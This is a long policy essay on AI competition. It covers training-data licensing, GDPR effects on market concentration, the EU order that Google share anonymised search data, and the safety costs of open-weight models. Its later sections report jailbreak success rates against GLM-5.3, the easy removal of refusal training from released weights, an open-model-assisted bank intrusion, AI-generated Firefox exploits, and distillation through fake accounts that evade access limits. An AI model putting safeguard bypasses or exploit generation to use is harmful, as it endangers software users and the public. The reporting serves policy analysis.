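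In *The Battle for Data*, a Meta-funded policy paper, Bartłomiej Biga (2026) argues that no rule can maximise both developers' access and owners' income. He is right about developers that could pay. But a start-up that cannot afford a licence pays the owner nothing whether or not the law requires one, so the owner loses no fee if the start-up trains for free. Its model may still take readers away. A rule that charges developers according to their ability to pay could therefore open access at little cost to authors.

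### Would a compulsory licence open access?

Under a collective licence, one organisation sells permission on behalf of many owners, so buyers don't have to negotiate with each one. STIM, the Swedish music rights society, launched one for AI training in 2025. Under a statutory or compulsory licence, owners cannot refuse, and the state sets the price or the method for calculating it.

The United States introduced a compulsory licence for music in 1909 because Congress feared a monopoly. The Aeolian Company, which made rolls for player pianos, had signed exclusive contracts with many music publishers. Under the new law, once a song's copyright owner had allowed one mechanical recording, anyone could make another for two cents a copy.

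India has considered a similar scheme for AI. In December 2025 a committee set up by the government's industry department (DPIIT) proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, with no opt-out for copyright owners. Once developers commercialised their models, they would pay a share of their revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, and a single non-profit body would distribute the money. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade body, dissented and asked for an exception like the EU's.

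The example below compares this method with a flat fee, assuming a fee of $100 million for a standard library or a royalty of 2 per cent of revenue.

| Developer | Annual revenue from AI | Flat fee | 2 per cent royalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | None | $100 million | Nothing |
| Start-up | $5 million | $100 million, or 20 times its revenue | $100,000 |
| Leading lab | $20 billion | $100 million, or 0.5 per cent of its revenue | $400 million |

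The royalty removes the small developer's disadvantage, and authors receive more from the leading lab than under the flat fee. How much each author receives depends on how many works the money is divided among. If $400 million a year were divided among one million books, each would earn $400. If it were divided among 100 million articles, songs and pictures, each would earn $4. Authors in the Bartz settlement received far more per book, but only because Anthropic had used pirated copies.

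Revenue is also hard to measure when AI is one feature of a larger product. Google earns money from advertisements beside search results, and a regulator would have to decide how much of that money comes from its AI summaries. A developer that gives a model away would owe nothing, even though another company might earn a great deal by running it.

The Indian scheme would not open private archives either. It would allow training only on works that the developer could already lawfully access, so it would not have forced Thomson Reuters to sell Ross a copy of Westlaw. Bloomberg, Adobe and Google would keep the advantage of their own collections. Legislators could remove that advantage only by making owners supply the data as well as permit its use, which would intrude much more on property and sometimes reveal trade secrets.

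The wider access would take away authors' right to refuse. An author who didn't want a model to learn their style could only collect the royalty, however small. This might be unlawful in the EU. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar examined a Belgian law on payments to publishers and performers, in a case that did not concern AI training (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026)). He accepted that a state can supervise negotiations between press publishers and online services, but said that publishers must remain able to refuse the use of their work and that both sides must be free not to sign. If the court agrees and applies the same principle to AI training, a European scheme would need an opt-out, which the owners of the most valuable archives would have the strongest reason to use.

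## Does privacy law protect the companies that already hold the data?

Google learns what people search for because they type it into Google. A rival with few users would have to get this information from another company, and the GDPR makes it harder for companies to share personal data than to use data they already hold. Each recipient needs its own legal ground and must normally tell people that it holds their data. People may agree when a service they use every day asks for consent, but few will read requests from 50 companies they have never heard of. Limits on sharing therefore favour companies that collect data directly from many users.

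The cost of complying with privacy law can also favour large companies. Every company has to keep records, assess risks and answer people who ask to see or delete their data. Much of this work costs a small company almost as much as a large one, so it takes a larger share of the small company's revenue, as a flat licence fee for copyrighted works would.

Large companies can also write their own privacy rules. In March 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the prompt that asks iPhone users whether an app may track them. The authority found that Apple had made the process needlessly complicated for other companies' apps, which hurt small publishers most, but it did not object to the prompt's aim.

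### What happened after the GDPR took effect

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) examines the technology vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used, such as companies that place advertisements or count visitors. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began in May 2018, the websites were using 15 per cent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent.

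The usual measure of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. Suppose one vendor serves 60 websites and four others serve 10 each. The index is 60² + 4 × 10², or 4,000. If the websites drop two of the small vendors, the leader's share rises to 75 per cent and the index to about 5,900, even though the leader has gained no customers.

Most of the increase in concentration that Johnson and colleagues found was among vendors that use personal data, where Google and Facebook gained share. By the end of 2018, the overall number of vendors and their concentration had returned to earlier levels, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. The study counted the websites each vendor served, not its revenue, so it does not show how much money moved to Google and Facebook.

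Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022) followed 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after it. They found that every large vendor lost business, but Google lost less than the others, so its share grew. Websites outside the GDPR's reach also cut back on their use of vendors, which makes it hard to find an unaffected group for comparison.

Research on apps found larger effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, but Janssen and colleagues argue that some of the missing new apps would have become popular, since nobody can tell in advance which will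 succeed. The estimate depends heavily on timing, so anything else that changed in the Play Store in mid-2018, when the GDPR took effect, could distort it.

In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in European and American technology companies. They found that the GDPR reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6 per cent relative to the US, and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 per cent. These are short-run estimates, and they would also include the effects of anything else that made the two markets diverge in those months.

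Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2022) studied company accounts across many countries and found that profits fell by about 8 per cent at companies exposed to the GDPR. The fall was almost twice as large at small technology companies, but large technology companies were mostly unaffected. This is the most direct evidence that the costs fall unevenly.

### Do these findings apply to AI?

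Advertising vendors depend on personal data that websites pass to them. An AI developer that trains on public web pages collects the text itself, so limits on data sharing matter less at that stage. They matter more when a platform holds the useful data. In May 2025 Meta began training on public posts by adults in the EU, after a court in Cologne refused to stop it. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal ground and let users object. A start-up would have the same legal ground but no comparable supply of posts.

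Chatbot conversations are similar to searches in this respect. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can see which answers make people rephrase a question or give up, and a rival would find it hard to buy that information lawfully. If this feedback improves models significantly, the advertising studies are a reasonable warning about AI.

The findings on apps apply best to small companies that build products on other companies' models, because they are similar to app developers in size and duties. The findings are least relevant to frontier developers, which spend far more on computing than on privacy compliance. Regulators have also delayed some of the largest companies. Italy's authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in 2024 after the Irish regulator intervened. OpenAI had no consumer business when the GDPR took effect and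 still overtook Google in chatbots.

Mert Demirer and colleagues came closer to AI in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), which studied companies' use of cloud computing. Two years after the GDPR, European companies stored 26 per cent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 per cent less computing. The researchers calculated that this was equivalent to a 20 per cent rise in the cost of data. But data minimisation is a principle of the GDPR, so legislators wanted some of this fall.

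### Orders to share search data

Courts and competition authorities can weaken a data holder's advantage by ordering it to share its data, but the data may include things people have told nobody else. The clearest cases concern Google Search. American users enter nine times as many searches on Google as on all its rivals combined, according to findings in the US monopoly case cited in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026).

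In that case, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. In September 2025 he ordered it to share part of its search index and some data about users' searches and clicks with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. Google appealed, and on 16 January 2026 it asked him to postpone the sharing (Reuters, *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*, 2026). It is unclear whether he agreed.

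The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' protection depends on the terms of the data-sharing order in the Google search case. Brookings' *Privacy protections in the Google search case* described the Justice Department's original proposal, under which Google would have removed identifying information with its ordinary techniques and a technical committee would have audited the recipients. In April 2026 people still expected the committee to recommend privacy safeguards later in the year. MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* quoted Google's argument that people outside the lawsuit "have an interest in what happens to their search queries". They do, but Google also had its own reason to keep the data, as OpenAI did when it objected to handing over chat logs.

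The EU imposed a similar duty by statute. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates gatekeepers, which are large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper that runs a search engine to give rival search engines fair access to data on what people searched for, saw and clicked. The gatekeeper must anonymise any personal data it shares.

Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but hardly anyone wanted it. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission issued binding measures on what Google must provide. In that decision the Commission did not find that Google had broken the law, and it imposed no fine. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes the old dataset and the Commission's reasons for rejecting it, and the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the new terms.

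| | Google's dataset from 2024 | The Commission's 2026 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data on delivery | 4.5 months on average | As little as seven days |
| Location of the searcher | Country | Region, where enough people share it |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Included if they offer web search |
| Price | Based on the data's value | Based on the cost of sharing, plus a limited return |

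Chatbot providers may use the data to improve how their chatbots find web pages, but not to train general-purpose models. The Commission included these providers to prevent Google from extending its advantage in search to its own chatbot.

### How a threshold removes rare searches

The rivals complained mainly about how Google anonymised the data. Google released a search only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It released figures for a result only if at least five signed-in users had viewed that result in the same country, on the same type of device, in the same quarter.

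Frequency thresholds are used because a search made by many people points to none of them. But a search can be rare without identifying anyone. Francis and Dewes (2026), in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, therefore proposed applying the threshold to each word instead of the whole search. The Commission chose a similar rule, which removes a search if fewer than 50 people have used one of its words, or a name or address in it, during the past year. The numbers of people in this example are invented.

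| Search | People who typed exactly this | People who used its rarest word | Threshold of 30 for the whole search | Threshold of 50 for each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| weather lisbon tomorrow | 200,000 | 5 million | Kept | Kept |
| vegan bakery open late lisbon | 20 | 90,000 | Removed | Kept |
| can a tenant repaint a rented balcony | 1 | 40,000 | Removed | Kept |
| parcel kx7714qz delayed | 1 | 1 | Removed | Removed |

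The word-level rule removes the parcel number, which could be used to identify a person, and keeps the balcony question, which anyone could have asked.

A threshold for whole searches removes a great deal because most distinct searches are rare. In a set of 1,000 searches, for example, four popular ones might appear 145 times each and the other 420 might each appear once. A threshold of 30 would keep only the four popular searches. It would remove 42 per cent of all the searches people made, but 99 per cent of the distinct ones (420 out of 424). Francis and Dewes estimated about the same proportions for Google's actual dataset. The Commission found that Google had removed between 90 and 100 per cent of unique searches.

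The missing searches are the ones a small search engine cannot learn from its own users. Suppose a rival has one ninetieth of Google's traffic. If Google sees the Lisbon weather search 200,000 times, the rival will see it more than 2,000 times, so Google's data on that search would add little. If 20 people a year look for the late bakery on Google, the rival will see that search about once in four and a half years. Google has also said that 15 per cent of the searches it receives each day are new, and a new search can never pass a threshold of 30 users.

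Google's old dataset could in principle have helped a rival. A search that 900 people make on Google would pass the threshold, while the rival itself would see it only about 10 times. But the data would arrive months late and without any detail about where in the country people were searching.

Francis and Dewes tested their method on searches from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that employs Dewes and stands to gain from Google's data. The method excluded less than 10 per cent of the English-language searches, and they estimated that it would exclude about 2 per cent at Google's scale, where more people use each word.

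### Is the shared data still anonymous?

The word threshold is one of several filters. The privacy engineer Damien Desfontaines, whom the Commission paid to help design them, described the method on his blog, writing as Ted, in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. Google first removes names, account numbers and exact times so that nobody can link one person's searches, as reporters did to trace the AOL searcher in 2006. After applying the threshold for rare words, Google deletes the longest 5 per cent of searches in each language, because these are more likely to be private text that someone pasted by accident.

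Google then replaces the searcher's location with a large region and the device with a broad type. At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language. If fewer do, Google gives only the country, and if there are still too few, it deletes the record. According to Desfontaines, 95 per cent of users are in groups of 25,000 or more. Google may link up to three successive searches if the user was refining the same question.

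Some risk remains, because a search about driving with epilepsy as a headteacher uses only common words and would pass the filters. A colleague who knew of one headteacher with epilepsy in the region might guess who had typed it, but could not use it to find that person's other searches.

The Commission used contracts and audits to address this remaining risk. Recipients must store the data separately from their other systems, delete it after 13 months and not try to identify anyone. An independent auditor must check a recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then every year.

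These choices follow the draft joint guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR. The Commission wrote them with the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, and opened them to public consultation in October 2025. The guidelines are unusual in two ways on search data. They allow contracts to support technical anonymisation if a binding decision imposes them on the gatekeeper, and they require Google to anonymise only the person who made the search. If Alice searches for Bob, the record must not identify Alice, but it may contain Bob's name. The GDPR still applies to Bob's data, so a rival that receives the record needs a legal ground for holding it.

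The argument for the guidelines is that a gatekeeper could otherwise use the strictest reading of one law as a reason not to comply with the other. Shared guidance also helps small search engines, which need the two regulators to agree on what data they may hold. The guidelines also explain a separate DMA rule that limits large companies' advantages by forbidding gatekeepers to combine personal data from different services without consent.

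The argument against them is that they accept a weaker form of anonymity because the data are useful to competitors. People who appear in other people's searches get less protection than the searchers do, and they never chose to use Google for this. *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, supported sharing search data but argued for one standard of anonymisation across EU law.

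The EDPB accepted the approach, but cautiously. In a letter to the Commission in May, the board's chair, Talus (2026), wrote that contracts could deal only with the risk left after Google had altered the data, and that the overall risk of identification had to be "insignificant". The board's comments also warned that the same measures might not be enough in other cases. Rijo (2026) reports that a lawyer has since argued that the letter conflicts with the board's own guidance.

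Google criticised the anonymisation method itself. The Next Web's *Google's top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU* reported Google's warning that someone could reverse the anonymisation in two hours. Desfontaines answered that Google had tested the April draft, ignored the contractual protections, and looked for the worst cases instead of measuring how often identification would succeed. In response to some of Google's tests, the Commission excluded advertisements, enlarged the regions and raised the minimum group size.

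Both arguments have some force because the dataset is so large. Google's earlier file had about 30 billion rows each quarter. If one row in a million identified a searcher, an attacker who picked a row at random would almost certainly fail, but 30,000 rows would still expose someone. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the rate for the final method. In *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the April draft for relying on rules of thumb. Differential privacy would give a mathematical guarantee, but Desfontaines thinks it would destroy too much of the data's value, as do Francis and Dewes.

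The International Center for Law & Economics made the opposite criticism in *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026). It argued that anonymisation would make the data less valuable by removing rare searches, and that the Commission should demand evidence that each type of data would improve rivals' services. This is a fair request because, although the word-level threshold makes the data much more useful than before, no rival has yet shown how much better its results become.

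### Who can use the data?

The privacy safeguards bring back the problem of fixed costs. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and must have offered a search engine there for two years or, if it is younger, have raised more than €50 million. It then has to pay for a separate computing environment and repeated audits. OpenAI can easily afford this, but a three-person search start-up will not qualify. Looser conditions would let almost anyone set up a fake search engine to obtain the data, so the Commission had to give up some competition to protect privacy.

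The audits do not apply equally to both sides. In *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, Rijo (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo asked who will check the figures Google supplies on its costs and filters. An inflated cost would raise the price of the data, and an over-sensitive personal-data filter would remove useful searches. The Commission reviews some of this information itself, but an outside auditor could test the filters on real searches.

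On 29 September 2026 Google appealed to the EU's General Court. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, quoted the Google executive Nick Fox as saying that people put questions to Search that they would not ask a spouse or doctor, and that most of the companies receiving the data would not be European. The recipients' nationality has little to do with whether they compete with Google, but it affects privacy because a company that takes the data outside Europe must ensure equivalent protection there.

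Google also asked the court to suspend the order until it decides the appeal, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The court does not seem to have ruled on that request by early December. Unless it suspends the order, Google must start sharing the data in January 2027, as the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirmed. Sharing the data before the appeal is decided puts privacy at risk, because nobody can be certain of recovering every copy if Google wins, but a suspension would hurt competition if Google loses, since its rivals would have spent more years without the data.

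### Easing the GDPR for AI training

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would loosen the GDPR. It would confirm legitimate interest as a legal ground for using personal data to train and operate AI, unless another law requires consent. Developers would have to limit the personal data they use and give everyone an unconditional right to object. They could keep sensitive data, such as health information, if they had tried to exclude it and removing it would take disproportionate effort.

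The proposal could help competition because a developer that trains on public web pages has no practical way to ask the people mentioned there for consent, whereas a platform can ask its users when they log in. If the law required consent for training, Meta could still build a large dataset, but a start-up could not. The European Data Protection Board had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest can cover AI training in some cases, so the main gain would be legal certainty, which is worth most to companies that can't pay lawyers to argue each case.

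But the change would make Meta's use of its own users' posts legally safer without giving anyone else those posts. It could therefore lower costs for small developers and still leave them further behind. People would also lose some control over their data, because the right to object is hard to use against a developer they have never heard of, and a developer cannot easily remove what a trained model has already learned.

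The proposed change to the definition of personal data would affect data sharing more directly. Information would not count as personal data for a company that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another company could. A hospital might replace patients' names with codes, keep the key, and give the records to a start-up developing a diagnostic model. If the start-up could not realistically identify the patients, the GDPR would not apply to its use of the records. The change builds on a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice and would help small companies that depend on data collected by others.

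The new definition would help data brokers in the same way. Patients could not ask the start-up to delete their records, and thieves who stole the records might match them with other information. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject the definition.

Legislators could make the right to object more useful by setting up one public register that every developer had to check before training. People would object once instead of writing to hundreds of companies, and a small developer would not need its own system for handling objections. A register could list websites and social media accounts fairly reliably, but it would work less well for names, because a developer could not tell which Maria Silva had objected.

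## Do open weights trade safety for competition?

A company that lacks Google's data can still build on a model that someone else trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. This helps small companies compete but removes most of the controls that developers use to prevent catastrophic misuse. The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, including Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models.

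### What a release gives and takes away

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also lists the benefits of open weights. Users can run the model privately, adapt it to their work and pay only for computing, and the developer cannot change or withdraw it later.

AISI compared the costs of open and closed models that did about equally well on its hacking tests. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, cost $0.28 per task, against $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

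The saving is smaller for the newest models. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Some closed models are cheap too. On an index of economically useful tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 60 at $0.68 per task, while xAI's closed Grok 4.6 scored 61 at $0.84, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

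These comparisons do not show how much open models have forced closed developers to cut prices. The newsletter Interconnects says costs fall very sharply once an open model can do a task, but by then the best closed models have moved on to more valuable tasks. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation. Airbnb already runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

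Cheap copies might also discourage investment. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes a claim by OpenAI's Dean Ball that this makes open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", and defends a mix of open and closed models. So far, closed developers have kept releasing stronger models even though open ones are only months behind, so any such effect has not stopped them from investing.

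Licences can bring back some of the dependence on developers that open weights are supposed to end. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 puts commercial obligations on companies that sell access to the model, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, reported that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate agreements.

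Open weights can also protect privacy. A law firm that refused Anthropic's 30-day retention rule could run an open model on its own servers and keep its clients' secrets in-house. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 175 ordinary laptops, so most firms would have to rent servers and trust a cloud company. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.

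Releasing a model's weights removes the safety protections that depend on the developer running the model. A closed developer can monitor use, ban an account, repair a filter, or withdraw a model, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Nobody can do this to copies that people have already downloaded. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but AISI warns that users with the weights can often undo this training easily.

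Recent open models refused little to begin with. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow help with developing exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws.

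In September and October 2026, an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on an open-weight DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee.

### Marginal risk

The bank attacks do not show how much harm the open model added, because the attacker might have succeeded with other tools. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes assessing it by naming a specific threat, describing the existing risk and defences, gathering evidence of what the model adds, considering how easily defenders could respond, and stating what remains uncertain.

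OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. This version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and was at most slightly better at biology than existing open models.

Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, four weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher overall. Attackers therefore gained little from Ergo unless it is unusually good at something dangerous, while American businesses gained a capable model from a domestic supplier. Withholding it would probably have harmed competition more than it improved safety.

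The answer can depend on what an open model is compared with. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot defended releasing K3.1 Pro by saying the model still trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. But those closed models have filters, and their providers can ban users. Someone whom Anthropic would block therefore gains more from an open copy than a comparison of test scores suggests.

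Small increases in capability can also add up to a large one. On a test of attacks against hardened software, Z.ai reported scores of 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2, 32.2 per cent for Kimi K3 and 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 scored fewer than eight points above GLM-5.2, which people could already download, but the best open score more than doubled within about three months. A regulator that compared each model only with the previous one could approve every release, so it would also need a fixed limit.

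Marginal risk applies to closed models too, because restricting one mainly hurts defenders if attackers can download an equally capable model. In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had reached this point. That was premature, because the best open model at the time was still months behind at hacking. Defenders also benefit from open models. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 in its defence.

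### How far behind are open models?

The gap between open and closed models determines how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a new ability. Estimates of the gap range from two to ten months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of overall ability. It counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind because no better open model had appeared. Ergo was 177 days behind.

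Epoch AI focused on cybersecurity, and Barry reported its findings in October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). This put it six to seven months behind closed models, although some of the scores come from only a few tests.

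In July, AISI ran its own hacking tests, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and 10 attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and nearly seven months earlier on the long attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

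| Estimate | Open model | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | About 3 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months |

Raschka's and Epoch's figures differ partly because they concern different models. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights after Epoch had published its estimate. Epoch also counted up to October, and the gap would have been four to five months if it had counted only to August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

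The tests also measure different abilities. Closed models made a large jump in hacking in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and open models took months to follow. But open models don't always lag further behind in hacking than in other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from December in overall ability and one from February in cybersecurity.

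The estimated gap also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, or the training data may have included the answers. The estimates also leave out unreleased closed models, so open models are further behind the labs' best models than the table suggests.

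The latest result suggests that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models has held roughly steady. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open model did about as well on three new simulated attacks as the closed one, which was released in June, five months before K3.1 Pro's weights were.

Defenders benefit from those months only if they use them to fix software and get the fixes to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

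### Removing dangerous material from training data

A protection is more likely to survive release if the model never learned the dangerous material. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro after noticing that the model became better at hacking as training went on. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in a later stage, then removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks.

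Moonshot then tested the released model and a version trained without the removal. For each task, the model received the source code of software with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the finished program, and had to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released model solved 81 per cent. The removal doubled the failure rate, but the released model was still very capable at hacking. Moonshot used its own test, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

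Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had better results with biology. They trained several models from scratch, some on data from which they had removed text about biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about those threats but were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as long as earlier protections had lasted. But these models had 6.9 billion parameters, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3, and they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool.

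Filtering may work better for biology because much of the dangerous knowledge is in specialised texts that software can recognise. Hacking uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming, so a developer cannot remove a model's hacking ability without damaging its programming ability. Filtering out security material also makes a model less useful to people who repair software.

### What the law can reach

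The AI Act exempts open-source models from some technical paperwork unless they have systemic risk, which the Commission presumes when a model exceeds its compute threshold. The provider of an open model with systemic risk has the same duties as a closed developer.

The exemption also depends on the licence, which must let anyone use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that require large users to get separate commercial permission, so Kimi K3's terms would probably disqualify it.

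This is a sensible compromise for small developers, whose models are unlikely to add much risk, but it works less well above the threshold. The Commission can require a provider to withdraw or recall a dangerous model, which would end access to a closed model. The provider of an open model could only remove the official download.

The United States has not banned Chinese open models. As of October 2026, it had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons, but this restricts what American companies may sell to Z.ai, not whether they may download its models. The White House's voluntary arrangement for testing powerful models reportedly does not cover open ones (The Next Web). An article in Tech Policy Press argues that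 a ban would be a terrible idea, but that open models should still have to meet requirements to reduce risk.

Officials are considering several other measures. Reuters reported in November that companies such as Airbnb might have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The House committees made 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions.

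These measures could make American companies less dependent on China, but they would do little to stop an attacker. Airbnb would obey a ban on Chinese models, but a criminal group could download the same weights from a server abroad. A ban would remove much of the benefit to competition and leave most of the risk. Stopping American open-weight development could be worse, because companies and governments elsewhere would turn to Chinese models, as an article in Just Security argued.

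Governments have more influence over the computers that run the models than over published weights. Few people own a machine that can run Kimi K3, so rules for cloud companies could make the model harder for small groups to use. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints. Such measures would help only for a time, because smaller models would gradually acquire the same abilities. The Chinese government could do more than any other by stopping releases, and it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

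### Distillation

American labs blame distillation for part of Chinese developers' progress. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and academics use it in research. The labs object when a rival does it without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic said that about 24,000 fake accounts had made 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so each account could pass for an ordinary customer's. A provider has to compare accounts to notice the pattern, which is another reason to store conversations. OpenAI accused people at DeepSeek of finding ways around its access limits.

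Copyright does little to protect the labs' model outputs, because American law does not protect text without a human author. The labs rely mainly on terms of service that forbid customers to train competing models on those outputs. This is hard to reconcile with the labs' own claim that training on other people's articles is fair use. Fake accounts are different because they deceive the provider about who is using the service and why.

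The two safety arguments for restricting distillation are that a copied model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, and that copying shortens the time defenders have to prepare. Hansen (2026) argues in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that restrictions would give the United States time to develop its models safely.

These arguments depend on whether distillation passes on dangerous abilities, and the evidence is mixed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, which did well on general tasks, on 41 hacking tasks. The model never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choosing, whereas the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that reliance on distillation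 might explain the shortfall.

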